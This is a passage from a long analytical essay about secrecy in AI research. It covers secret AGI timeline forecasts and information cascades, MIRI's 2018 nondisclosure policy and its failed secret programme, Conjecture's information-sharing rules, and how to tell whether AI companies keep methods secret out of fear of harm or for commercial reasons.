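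A funder still has to decide what to do about a researcher who can offer no evidence yet. One participant in the later discussion proposed giving such researchers something like academic tenure, so that they could pursue dangerous ideas without having to publish them. Under this proposal, others would not have to trust the researchers' opinions or follow their instructions when these rested on hidden work. This seems sensible. A donor may rationally pay for a project with a 10% chance of success, but a student would be foolish to leave university because the project's leader privately expects AGI in five years.

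### Counting the witnesses

When one person makes a forecast and says the reasons are secret, that may not be much evidence, but outsiders often hear the same forecast from several such people. If a listener starts at 20% and five researchers each claim to have secret reasons, with each claim independently doubling the odds that the forecast is right, the listener should end up at 89%. If all five are repeating what one of them said at a private meeting, the odds double only once, and the listener should end up at 33%.

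In what economists call an information cascade, people see others acting on a belief, assume they have good reasons and act on it too, until nearly everyone is following a few people at the front. One LessWrong user compared it to passengers changing platforms at a British railway station, where only a few can see the departure board and the rest follow them. That usually works well, but the user had also walked confidently out of an unfamiliar station on a guess and found a crowd following. The user worried that people were changing their plans because of short AI timelines while many of the best-informed people advised against sharing the reasons.

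Private discussion improves arguments, but every conversation also makes the members' opinions less independent, and an outsider can't tell whether ten confident people have ten reasons or one. According to one rumour, the alarm at MIRI came from a speaker at a conference on AI risk. Someone who had half believed this for two or three years mentioned it in the LessWrong discussion. Another user there had already called the idea that MIRI's staff were deferring to that speaker "not even remotely reasonable". Published reasoning would have made the rumour much easier to check.

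Daniel Kokotajlo thought that cascades and silence mostly push opinion the other way, towards long timelines. He had asked people for their "inside view", based on their own reasoning alone, and for their overall view after considering other people's opinions. The inside views gave shorter timelines. He also said that people who expected AGI within 15 years often kept this to themselves or were evasive about their arguments because they feared spreading dangerous information, and that the public found short timelines stranger than long ones. He called his evidence weak, and the person he was arguing with had already pointed out that surveys of machine-learning experts gave much longer timelines.

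The effect could be large. If 50 forecasters expect AGI within 15 years and 50 expect it later, but only 40% of the first group speak in public against 80% of the second, the public hears from 20 in the first group and 40 in the second. It would conclude that a third of forecasters expect AGI within 15 years, when half do. An anonymous survey that asks for forecasts without reasons would avoid most of this problem.

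The same imbalance can affect a debate about technical arguments. Another of Taylor's readers imagined someone writing that biological weapons are too difficult for terrorists to use. An expert who knows better will not reply with instructions, so the writer seems to have won, even though nobody on the other side was free to answer. Taylor had admitted that she would have written a very different essay, or none, if she had seen merit in the technical arguments for AGI arriving soon. Someone in the AI risk field had also discouraged her from writing publicly about those arguments, in case this sped up progress. So a sceptical essay that gets no good reply is weaker evidence than it would be in a field where everyone speaks freely.

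When people who expect AGI soon don't say so, the public thinks it is further away than informed people do. Companies looking for investment have the opposite effect. Nobody knows which effect was larger in 2019. By the mid-2020s, several company leaders were predicting AGI soon, so Kokotajlo's point probably applies less now than when he made it.

### Sutskever declines to answer

Ilya Sutskever gave a forecast of this kind in November 2025, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel titled *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. The interview was about Safe Superintelligence (SSI), the company Sutskever co-founded after leaving OpenAI. Sutskever argued that today's models are much worse than people at generalising, or applying what they learn to new situations. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours, with no one scoring every move. Patel asked how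 people do this and how researchers would have to rethink training so that a machine could.

Sutskever said he had many opinions on the question, but that "we live in a world where not all machine learning ideas are discussed freely". He added that there was probably a way to do it, since humans show it is possible, and that this pointed to some principle of machine learning. The one reason he gave for doubt was that human neurons might do more computing than people think.

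Later in the interview he nevertheless forecast a system that learns as well as a human, and then becomes superhuman, in 5 to 20 years. He also said that current methods would go some distance and then "peter out", and that nobody yet knew how to build the system he had in mind.

A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that Sutskever avoided the essential question, then spent much of the interview describing a world with superintelligence. SSI's website says that superintelligence is within reach, and the critic asked what the public should make of that claim when the person behind it won't explain his thinking. A commenter on the critique asked why the forecast was 5 to 20 years rather than 5 to 20 months or 50 to 200 years, and said people should disregard the number entirely if it was only a gut feeling.

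Sutskever did give a decent public argument that human-like learning is possible. The argument doesn't show when researchers will discover how to achieve it, though, and his secret ideas may not either. When Patel asked what SSI would do differently, Sutskever said he had some promising ideas and wanted to find out whether they were correct. A person with an untested idea can't know how many years of work remain, which fits his wide range. Disregarding his forecast entirely would still go too far, because he had helped bring about several of the field's main advances and had seen how long they took. It makes sense to treat the forecast as an experienced researcher's guess and give it no extra weight for the ideas he withheld.

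Outsiders can also look at what people do. Patel mentioned that SSI's former chief executive, a co-founder, had left for Meta, which seemed unlikely if the company was making great discoveries. Sutskever replied that Meta had offered to buy SSI while SSI was raising money at a $32 billion valuation, and that he had refused. Turning down that much money is good evidence that he believed in his ideas. The co-founder's departure is weaker evidence of doubt, because the move also brought the co-founder a lot of money quickly. Neither fact shows whether the ideas work.

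Sutskever's refusal gave something away as well. Discussing what would happen if one company found the right approach, he said that its product would not show others how to do the same, but would show them that something different was possible, "and that is information". His own answer pointed rivals towards generalisation as the problem to work on, and suggested that at least one leading researcher thought he saw a way to solve it. (They might have guessed this already, since he had been talking about generalisation for half an hour.)

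### What fast progress proved

Someone who refused to believe any of these forecasts in 2019 would have done badly. In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd scored forecasts against the previous 18 months of progress in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were mostly too optimistic, but only slightly.

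Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. Todd also underestimated the pace of progress. He predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and they reached 94% by September.

Shorter-term forecasts look more accurate. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for FrontierMath in 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Forecasters expected 60% on OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, and models got 72.6%. The median forecast for Cybench, a test of hacking skills, was 20 percentage points too low. Forecasters again underestimated progress on the last two tests, but at the end of 2025 their forecasts still looked reasonably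 good, and much of the surprise came the following year.

This record favours shorter timelines, because if forecasters have repeatedly expected too little, an outsider should suspect that their estimates for AGI are also too late. Taylor's essay explained why people might exaggerate, but a claim that brings in money can also be true. One reader returned to the essay after six years and admitted to having been far too pessimistic about AI's economic effects. This reader wrote that the people promoting AI in 2019 had been right that others underrated it, "whatever their incentives".

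It is much harder to conclude that the secret reasons were good, because public reasons supported the same forecast. In March 2025 Todd publicly argued that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility, based on four sources of progress that anyone could read about: larger initial training runs, reinforcement learning, more computing time per answer, and software that lets models work as agents. He expected all four to keep improving models through 2028, and so far they have. Readers accused him of believing company hype, but he underestimated progress.

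By Bayes' rule, seeing fast progress is only weak evidence that a secret argument was sound if public trends already made fast progress likely. The listener in the earlier example gave a 33% chance that the speaker's secret argument was sound. If he thought fast progress was 80% likely given a sound argument and 70% likely without one, seeing it would raise his 33% only to 36%. If he had thought fast progress just 20% likely without a sound argument, seeing it would raise his 33% to 67%. But he should first ask whether the 20% was too low, since Todd's public argument was also available to him.

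The success of company leaders' forecasts is better evidence for private knowledge, because they had seen models that the public had not. But this told them what systems could already do, which has little to do with knowing a secret method. Leaders also decide how much to spend, which helps their predictions come true. And when progress is fast, the most optimistic forecasters will look wise. The same optimism looked mistaken in 2021, when radiologists were still at work five years after Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, had predicted that AI would replace them.

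Sutskever's forecast can't be scored yet, since even the early end of his range is 2030. Nothing in the first year has supported his prediction that current methods would fade, but he said they would make some progress first.

Kokotajlo, by contrast, published his reasoning. In August 2021 he wrote an essay describing how he expected AI to develop year by year until 2026, and he later evaluated it in Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. Readers can check which steps came true, whether they happened for the reasons he gave, and where he was lucky. When the reasons for a correct forecast are secret, readers learn only that the forecaster was right once. The people who cited secrecy in 2019 could now allow the same check by publishing any of their old arguments that have since become common knowledge.

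## A research institute that made silence its default

In November 2018 MIRI, the non-profit that Nate Soares then ran, stopped publishing most of its research. MIRI announced that most results would stay inside the institute unless somebody decided to release them, usually because release promised a specific benefit for safety. It also gave its reasons at length, which makes it possible to compare what it hoped for with what followed. (Several staff wrote the announcement together, but Soares signed it and many of the ideas were his.)

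MIRI called its work "deconfusion", meaning learning to think about a topic without accidentally talking nonsense. In 1700, even the best mathematicians got confused when they subtracted infinity from both sides of an equation. Students today avoid this confusion because later mathematicians found better concepts. MIRI wanted equally good concepts for "optimization" and for "aiming" an AI at a task. In 2017 it also began looking for a new way to build AI that people could understand more easily than neural networks trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a network in many small steps to reduce its errors. MIRI kept the technical details of this programme secret.

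### Interval arithmetic or probability theory

Soares worried that concepts which make AI safer might also make it more powerful, and gave two examples.

In interval arithmetic, a computer works with a lower and an upper bound instead of a single rounded number. The square root of a number between 3.9 and 4.1, for example, lies between 1.97 and 2.03. This tells the user how large the error can be, but it doesn't make any calculation faster. If MIRI's insights were like that, it should spread them as widely as possible.

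Probability theory, by contrast, was central to how people discovered machine learning, even though it isn't enough on its own to build an image classifier and a programmer can build one without thinking much about it. If MIRI's insights were like probability theory, publishing them might speed up dangerous work years later. Soares thought it was very hard to tell in advance which kind an insight was, so he favoured delaying publication, possibly for a very long time.

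Uncertainty about an idea's uses is a reason to publish as well as a reason for silence, because the idea might help safety in ways nobody foresaw. MIRI also had few rivals, which by the earlier calculation makes silence more valuable if an idea is right.

A member of a small team that later worked with Soares under a confidentiality agreement explained how secrecy can determine whether a project with a low chance of success is worth trying. The team feared that sharing its ideas would create a 15% chance of greatly boosting capabilities, whether or not the project succeeded. Suppose success does 100 units of good and such a boost does 20 units of harm. An open project with a 2% chance of success would then do 2 units of good and 3 of harm on average, for a net loss of 1. With a 10% chance, it would have a net gain of 7. The team member said it is hard to tell 10% from 1% for a project like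 this. They also wanted the work to become less private over time, because nobody could give useful feedback without hearing the ideas.

Soares added that the danger of publishing matters less if timelines are short, because if deep learning was already close to general AI in 2018, MIRI's new foundations would have had little time to influence it. He was unwilling to rely on this because people at MIRI disagreed about timelines. In the eight years since, progress has still come from neural networks trained by gradient descent, so by his reasoning the risk of publishing was probably smaller than it looked.

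### Thinking in a closed room

Many MIRI researchers, including Soares, noticed that they shied away from ideas when they had not yet worked out whether those ideas could help capabilities. MIRI tried closed rooms and retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would get out except perhaps after a slow and annoying approval process. People reported that they thought more freely there and took their brainstorming further. A reader familiar with biosecurity recognised the problem, since publicly discussing how to prevent an attack can give somebody the idea for it.

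This is probably the best of Soares's reasons, but the evidence for it is thin. The participants were judging themselves, and a retreat differs from an office in more than secrecy. MIRI later said that small research retreats often produce unusually good conversations, and attributed much of this to their novelty and fixed length. The argument also supports a milder policy, in which researchers talk privately for six months and then publish unless they find a reason not to. MIRI had already done something like this with logical induction, a theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements nobody has proved yet. According to one supporter, MIRI took almost six months to decide whether to release the theory.

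Explaining half-formed ideas also takes time. Michael Faraday filled hundreds of pages with notes on electricity and magnetism, which James Clerk Maxwell later reduced to a few equations. Soares thought most scientists could reasonably skip the notes and wait for the equations. He had solved the original version of an old MIRI problem, about how an AI could trust the successors it builds. He said a paper would be out soon, or at least eventually, but about a year later it had still not appeared.

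But writing also helps people find out what they think. Soares himself said that writing the logical induction paper had made its authors less confused. And a shortage of time is a reason to publish rough notes instead of polished papers, not to keep the notes secret. A commenter on Bensinger's *On MIRI's new research directions* (2018), which brought the announcement to LessWrong, suggested that MIRI publish rough notes on anything it was confident was safe.

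Finally, Soares thought outsiders would lose little. Machine-learning researchers did not use logical induction, and people who had read MIRI's papers often misunderstood why it had written them. This seems to conflict with the fear that the same ideas could advance capabilities. Both can be true if an idea is useless now and powerful in ten years, but then the secret has to last ten years, and in the meantime it mostly affects the few people who share MIRI's interests. One such person, a commenter planning a dissertation on AI systems with limited effects on the world, expected to be frustrated at duplicating insights MIRI already had. Another commenter worried about young people who might join MIRI in five years and would normally prepare by reading its work.

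### The price MIRI expected to pay

MIRI admitted that the policy would make it harder to collaborate with outside researchers who cared about the same problems. It also expected to have more trouble finding recruits, get less feedback from visitors, and leave donors unable to tell whether its work deserved support. Soares thought these drawbacks would be substantial but still expected research to go significantly faster overall.

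Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* presented the decision as a break with the openness of computer science. It quoted Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, who thought the step was useful, if only because it would produce data about its consequences. On LessWrong, Ben Pace thought that secrecy made sense for a group focused entirely on research but was a very bad way to build a field.

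Donors had a harder problem. One donor, who reviewed AI safety organisations every year, pointed out that refusing to pay for secret work encourages researchers to reveal dangerous ideas for money, while paying on trust lets charlatans take advantage of donors. An institute that didn't publish might have exciting secrets, but it might also have produced nothing, or enjoy believing that it had secrets. The reviewer suggested that large donors could read the hidden work and vouch for it to small ones.

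MIRI kept its funding under this policy, receiving about $6.4 million in 2020, more than two-thirds of it from Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker. People who followed that relationship recalled that Open Philanthropy had thought poorly of MIRI's research until it read the logical induction paper. So MIRI may have been able to stay funded while silent partly because of a reputation it had earned by publishing. A new institute with no published work would find it much harder to raise money under the same policy.

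### Not asking a colleague

Jessica Taylor, whose essay on secret timelines came up earlier, worked at MIRI from 2015 to 2017 and described its secrecy in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021). (CFAR, the Center for Applied Rationality, was a closely connected organisation that ran workshops.) She says that MIRI told researchers not to ask each other what they were working on, because a colleague with a secret project might then have to reveal that it existed. They were supposed to talk to an executive instead, who could connect people with similar projects. She left before the 2018 announcement, so her account may not describe how the later policy worked.

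Such a rule makes it harder for researchers to find out that they can help each other. Twenty researchers form 190 pairs, any of which might otherwise discover this over lunch, but the rule leaves one executive to spot all the useful matches.

Taylor says MIRI became very secretive after its leaders started to expect AI sooner. Soares thought short timelines made leaks less dangerous. These accounts are compatible because Soares also wanted secrecy for speed, which matters more when time is short.

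Some readers with experience of classified work thought the rule sounded normal. Armies and intelligence agencies tell people only what they need to know, since even trustworthy people slip up. Taylor replied that MIRI's rule hid only who had a secret project, and that MIRI could have let people say they had one without saying what it was. That seems right. Another reader suspected that many researchers preferred to say nothing because it was easier than remembering what they were allowed to say. Taylor answered that the rule had been compulsory.

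Soares thought Taylor was truthfully reporting what she remembered but had misunderstood him in several places. His example concerned a plan for using advanced AI, and he did not dispute the rule about colleagues in that reply. He was more critical that December in the thread *Experimental Two-Axis Voting*, which discussed a second essay by Taylor. He found many of her claims "rooted in truth, but weirdly distorted".

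### The secret programme fails

MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) reported that the research begun in 2017 had "largely failed". Soares meant by this that neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to make it their main work. He did not know whether the team had carried out the research badly, the problem was too hard, or the theory was wrong. Part of the trouble was that progress had been too slow for a field with a deadline. Some staff left, while others tried to rescue the work or moved on to different experiments.

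MIRI had expected secrecy to speed up its research, so the slow progress counts against that expectation, though open research might have been just as slow. If the work had been public, an outside expert might have found a fatal flaw in it in 2018. But one supporter argued in 2019 that MIRI was losing little criticism, because outsiders such as Paul Christiano had already been saying they didn't see how its public work would succeed.

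Sabien, a MIRI employee giving a personal opinion, has since said that the research push was absolutely the right bet but produced "(essentially) nothing". (Sabien dates the push to 2020 and 2021, slightly later than MIRI's own history does.) Sabien thought much better of MIRI's agent foundations research, a largely public programme on the theory of how an AI system should reason and make decisions.

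The secret programme was more speculative than the public one and needed much more engineering, so secrecy may not be why it seems to have achieved less. Published ideas also have an advantage in any such comparison, because other researchers can build on them. Taylor, too, doubted that MIRI's private research was as good as its earlier public work, but she had learned almost nothing about the secret projects while she was there and admitted that disillusionment might be affecting her judgment.

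MIRI did at least announce the failure. An organisation using secrecy to hide idleness would have had little reason to do that, and MIRI held no formal fundraiser that winter. But the update didn't explain the failed ideas in enough detail for others to learn from them. If the theory was wrong, publishing it would do little harm and could save somebody years of work, but if the team had only carried it out badly, somebody else might succeed with it, and the original reason for secrecy would remain. Soares did not know which was true, so he could not safely treat the secret as worthless.

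### From silence to publicity

In 2018 MIRI left public outreach to others because it thought it was better at research. In 2023, under a new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, it reversed this and announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. Its main policy goal was an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans. MIRI had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and the public had taken its warnings more seriously than MIRI expected. An article by Yudkowsky was the most-read page on Time magazine's website for a week. One staff member disagreed in a note to the announcement, arguing that research was still MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term.

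The change did not require MIRI to reveal any methods. MIRI now describes candid communication as a good default, but it still seems to keep some of its research secret. A staff member asked about the institute's public communication said that it had explained its research badly, partly because "we were/are keeping our work secret on purpose".

### Deciding who may know

In 2023 Soares applied his argument to interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained neural networks. He supported this research and guessed that the field was not yet close to insights that would greatly improve capabilities. But he expected that if the field succeeded well enough to matter, researchers would stumble on such insights before they had made AI safe, and would then need to work in private. He hoped they would share freely within a network of people from different organisations who had promised not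 to use what they learned to advance capabilities. He thought privacy was much more important for research aimed directly at capabilities.

This is milder than MIRI's 2018 policy. The field stays open while it is small and needs recruits, and the network would preserve some of the collaboration that MIRI gave up. But someone has to recognize when to close the field, and by then many people who never promised anything will have the training and tools to find the next insight themselves.

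Conjecture, the alignment start-up whose estimates of leaks appeared earlier, wrote down detailed rules for sharing with some people and not others.

| Level | Who may know | What it takes to open it further |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Secret | People named on a written list | Every member of the project and a company coordinator agree to make it private |
| Private | Stated groups, such as Conjecture's staff or another safety organisation | Every member agrees, and so does a strong majority of trusted outsiders |
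| Public | Anyone | Already open, and nobody can take it back |

Anyone can ask to start a secret project, and the coordinator has to justify a refusal. Staff may say only that they are working on something secret, which is the arrangement Taylor would have preferred at MIRI.

The publishing rule gives every member of a project a veto. If each person mistakenly objects to a useful idea 16% of the time, as in the earlier figures, a team of five would block its publication 58% of the time, before the outsiders gave their opinion. Conjecture may have accepted this because it thought a leak could be catastrophic, but the rule could also hold back a lot of good safety research.

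Soares's network would be something like Conjecture's private level. Conjecture told its staff to use that level sparingly and to make things secret or public where they could, because it is hard to keep track of who belongs to a loosely defined group. This is a practical objection to Soares's network, because a dozen people who know each other can keep a promise fairly easily, but a field that is trying to grow will soon have hundreds of people.

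Conjecture also considered how secrecy affects the people who keep it. Many of its employees were young immigrants who socialized mostly with colleagues, and they often talked about work. The company considered giving everyone at least one project they could discuss, or letting them describe a secret project in outline to a trusted friend. It also leaned towards not hiring people who find secrecy difficult. These are sensible precautions, but the document covers only what Conjecture planned, not how well it worked.

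### What one case can show

Clark was right that MIRI's decision would generate data, but nearly all of it concerns the costs. Outsiders know that few papers appeared and that they learned little from a programme that ended after more than three years. They can't tell whether reading MIRI's notes would have led some laboratory to a discovery, because no comparable institute had the same ideas and published them.

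The failure of these ideas is weak evidence that keeping them secret prevented little. Ideas that did not work for their inventors probably would not have worked for others either, although a laboratory with many more engineers might have got further. MIRI could find out more by showing its old notes to a few trusted researchers who worked at the leading laboratories in 2018 and asking whether the ideas would have helped them. If they all said no, MIRI could publish the notes.

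## Telling protective secrecy from commercial secrecy

MIRI had nothing to sell and expected silence to make recruiting harder, so outsiders had little reason to doubt that it kept quiet for fear of doing harm. Most silence about frontier methods now comes from companies, which may fear the harm a method could do and also expect to make billions from it.

If a laboratory hides a training method for two years, anyone who wants its rivals to progress more slowly benefits from the same delay whether the laboratory acted for profit or out of fear of harm. But the motive helps predict what the laboratory will do when safety and profit conflict, for example when it finds a dangerous flaw in its own product.

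### How the laboratories closed

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI wrote that it published most of its research but expected "safety and security concerns" to reduce how much it published. It did not give competition as a reason. It also expected that sharing research on safety, policy and standards would become more important.

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text, and held back the full version because people might use it to produce spam and fake news. It released larger versions over the following months and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Some critics called the delay a publicity stunt, but OpenAI had no product to protect at the time, and it published a paper describing the model's design. Companies now usually make their models available and keep the designs secret.

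By March 2023 OpenAI had a product, and its report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, hardware, training data and training method, citing "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told The Verge that month that competition was the more important reason at the time, though he expected safety to matter more later.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had also tightened its rules, placing a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI and often requiring researchers to convince several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes one researcher who could not imagine the company now releasing the transformer papers, which the whole field built on. DeepMind said it remained committed to publishing.

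### What companies disclose now

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, measures how much companies tell the public. Its third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators for their main model. Thirty-four indicators cover what went into the model, such as data and computing power; 30 cover the model itself, including its abilities and risks; and 36 cover how people use it and how the company handles problems.

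A company gets one point for each indicator on which it discloses enough. Two people independently scored every answer and agreed 89% of the time. Companies could then correct or add to their answers, which raised their scores by almost 10 points on average.

| Company | 2024 score | 2025 score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IBM | 64 | 95 |
| Writer | 56 | 72 |
| Google | 47 | 41 |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 |
| Meta | 60 | 31 |
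| Mistral | 55 | 18 |
| xAI | Not scored | 14 |

The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to just under 41. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites these averages as evidence that AI companies have become less transparent.

The 17-point fall exaggerates the change, because only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same, several became stricter, and the list of companies changed. Wan and colleagues give numerical changes for eight companies, which lost about 6 points on average. That average includes a combined gain of 47 points by IBM and Writer. The other six, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, lost an average of 15.5. Some information disappeared. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as the provider of its computing power in 2024 but named no provider in 2025.

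The Social Science Research Council summarises the AI Index as finding that today's most capable models are among the least transparent. This is true of how companies train them. OpenAI and Anthropic earned at most 3 of the 34 points for disclosing what went into their models, while IBM earned all 34, and companies disclosed least about the models thought to have used the most computing power. But the big laboratories' total scores were in the middle, well above those of xAI and the image company Midjourney.

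IBM also has less to keep secret. It estimated the total cost of its small Granite model at $10 million, and nobody expects that model to lead to superintelligence. The most capable models are both the most valuable and potentially the most dangerous, so greater secrecy about them fits either a commercial or a protective motive.

Only three of the 100 indicators concern training methods, so the index can't show much about whether companies are hiding important ingredients. A company can earn as many points for disclosing its water use and its terms of use as for disclosing the stages of training and what each was meant to achieve. It gets no credit for details it shows only to government testers. Companies that wrote their own reports scored about twice as high as those that didn't, partly because they revealed things outsiders could not have found. The index also covers models from around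 the first half of 2025, such as OpenAI's o3, and newer models have since overtaken them.

The companies' explanations are more revealing than their scores. Where Anthropic disclosed nothing, it usually said the information was proprietary and that it was protecting "competitive advantages and intellectual property". It gave this answer for 27 indicators, without mentioning danger. Google gave more specific reasons. It said figures for computing power, combined with other details, could help competitors work out its approach and "bad actors" find weaknesses. It also said describing its training data could help someone poison it by planting material that makes a model misbehave.

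Companies also keep some things secret because of legal risk. Wan and colleagues point out that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from saying what they trained on, and that publishing a model's risks could expose a company to claims from people the model harms.

### Four questions about motive

When a company has both protective and commercial reasons to stay silent, its silence doesn't show which motive it is acting on. We can tell only when the two motives would lead to different choices.

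| Question | If the company mainly fears harm | If it mainly fears competitors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does it sell to customers what it hides from rivals? | It limits sales when use is dangerous | It sells as widely as it can |
| Does it withhold safety results too? | Only if they reveal something dangerous | Yes, if they embarrass it or help a rival |
| Would it share the secret with a rival that had better safeguards? | Yes | No |
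| When does the secrecy end? | When the danger has passed | When the advantage has gone |

A company that sells a model may still be sincere in saying that it hides the method for safety. If it fears that others would use the method to build something more powerful, it can consistently sell the model's answers and keep the method secret. But sales also fund larger models and show rivals what is possible, so a company that badly wanted to slow the race would hesitate to sell.

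Safety results are probably the best evidence, because outsiders can often see whether a company publishes them. In the 2025 index, 12 of the 13 companies reported tests of their models' abilities when they released the models, but only four reported tests of the risks. Some of the other nine may not have tested for risks at all, which would be worse than withholding the results.

Companies rarely have to answer the question about a safer rival. OpenAI promised in its charter that if another project shared its values, cared about safety and came close to artificial general intelligence first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. It said a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. This is a clear protective commitment, but OpenAI would decide which projects qualified and has never publicly acted on it. It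 is more practical to ask whether a company shows its secrets to outsiders who do not compete with it.

When a company stops keeping a method secret, the timing can mislead us about why it kept the secret if the safety and commercial reasons ended together. Once every laboratory has the method, hiding it protects neither the public nor the company.

The answers help the researcher with the two techniques decide whether telling her employer counts as keeping her secret, because a company that hides her idea from rivals for profit will still use it.

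### GPT-4, DeepMind's papers and Claude Mythos Preview

OpenAI sold access to GPT-4 from the day it published the report, so it was not trying to keep the model's abilities from the public. It also published a long account of the model's dangers, including harmful answers from early versions, so it did not hide its safety results in general. When OpenAI removed GPT-4 from ChatGPT in April 2025, it still had not published the model's size, although several companies had by then released comparable or better models that anyone could download. Neither safety nor competition explains this continued secrecy very well, unless the old details would have revealed something about newer models. Sutskever's statement that competition mattered more than safety is better evidence of OpenAI's motive than any of these facts.

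DeepMind's embargo looks mainly commercial. A method that is dangerous because others could build on it will usually still be dangerous after six months, whereas a six-month lead is worth a lot in a fast-moving market. According to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, researchers told the Financial Times that DeepMind had also held back work in which Google's models did worse, and work that showed weaknesses in OpenAI's models. Holding back the work on OpenAI's models could be protective, since researchers normally give a company time to fix a flaw before publishing it. There is no obvious protective reason to hide Google's own poor results.

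In 2023 Nate Soares applauded DeepMind for keeping a lower profile. He may have been right about its motives then, but the later rules show how easily an outsider could mistake commercial restraint for protective restraint.

Anthropic's 2026 decision about Claude Mythos Preview looks much more protective. The model could find serious security flaws in software, and Anthropic gave access only to a small group of organisations so that defenders could prepare, according to Anews. Anthropic told the public what the model could do and gave up sales to everyone else. The decision also helped Anthropic commercially, because it brought publicity and made distillation harder for rivals. But a company interested only in money would probably have sold the model more widely.

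Anthropic seems to have restricted one model mainly out of fear, although it had told the index that it kept its training details secret for competitive reasons. Outsiders should judge each decision separately instead of deciding whether a company is trustworthy in general.

Former employees have also complained about secrecy that would protect a company's reputation. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research about the risks of AGI, and that communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what was appropriate to publish. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* reports a later complaint that OpenAI suppressed economic research. OpenAI denied this and said it had expanded that work. A study of AI's effect on jobs would not help anyone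 build a model, so neither danger nor trade secrets would justify suppressing one.

### The companies' defence

Theft is a real threat to AI companies. In January 2026 a jury in California convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had copied thousands of pages about Google's AI computing systems, and prosecutors said he meant to benefit China. A company that expects spies has good reason to restrict who can read its training code, even if the restriction also increases its profits.

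This argument applies to code, detailed methods and model weights, but not to what a company pays the people who prepare its data or whether its model failed a safety test. Companies can sometimes be open about security too. Wan and colleagues found that 8 of the 13 companies, including Google and Anthropic, described how they prevent theft of their weights in enough detail to earn the point.

Companies also need to recover what they spend. Suppose a laboratory spends $1 billion testing a hundred ideas and finds three that work. If it publishes them immediately, its rivals get them for free, and its investors may refuse to fund the next hundred. This is a good argument for secrecy if you want AI to advance quickly. But someone who fears superintelligence might want investors to refuse, so the argument conflicts with the protective case for secrecy. Bostrom made a related point when he said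 that forcing every company to share its methods could slow progress.

Finally, trade secrets are lawful. American law protects information that is valuable because others do not know it, if the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Rivals may still discover the same thing independently or work it out from a product they bought. The requirement to take reasonable steps gives a company a legal reason to enforce its confidentiality rules even against well-meaning staff, since a court might not protect a secret that employees shared freely.

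It would be unfair to treat ordinary commercial secrecy as a sign of bad character. Companies are hardest to defend when they describe a commercial secret as a safety measure, because this gives outsiders less reason to believe them when the danger is real.

### Working from outside

University researchers often have to study methods that the leading laboratories have already replaced. If a doctoral student starts a three-year project on a method that the laboratories abandoned 18 months earlier, they will have stopped using it four and a half years before she finishes. This delay matters little for a general theory of learning, but a lot for a technique meant to make the newest models safe.

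Outsiders could ask OpenAI's o1 questions but could not examine how training had changed it. Once DeepSeek published R1, they could study a similar model directly. Publishing R1 also helped any laboratory that wanted to build such a model.

Secrecy also makes people repeat each other's work. If six laboratories each spend $5 million on an idea that fails, publishing the first failure could have saved the other five a total of $25 million. For someone who wants capabilities research to go slower, this waste is an advantage, because it adds to the delay that silence is supposed to cause. But safety researchers waste effort in the same way, and they have fewer resources. Failed safety methods seem particularly worth publishing, since they usually give rivals little to build on.

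The obvious way to learn current methods is to join a company. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's research and engineering staff has grown by about 97% a year and Anthropic's by 152%, according to Zeki Data, which tracks 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. The figures do not show how many of these people joined to learn the methods and how many joined for the money.

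Three in five of the people who left DeepMind in the past year went to three rivals, Anthropic (25%), Meta (21%) and OpenAI (14%). Contracts forbid them to hand over documents or trade secrets, but they still know which approaches failed. A method that DeepMind doesn't publish may therefore reach its closest competitors before it reaches a university.

Zeki's founder told Nolan that DeepMind's staff losses coincided with its tighter publication rules, and Zeki thinks the rules may have made the lab less attractive to research-minded staff. That is plausible for people who joined to do open science, but it can't fully explain the departures, since the most popular destination was Anthropic, which discloses almost nothing about training. Current and former staff mentioned large offers from rivals, low morale and the chance to own stock before a company goes public.

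An expert who joins a company for access usually has to sign a confidentiality agreement. In 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind wrote in an open letter that such agreements stopped them from voicing concerns about risk. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that the signatories offered few details. One would expect that if the agreements worked, but also if the signatories had little to tell.

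### The dismissal of three safety researchers

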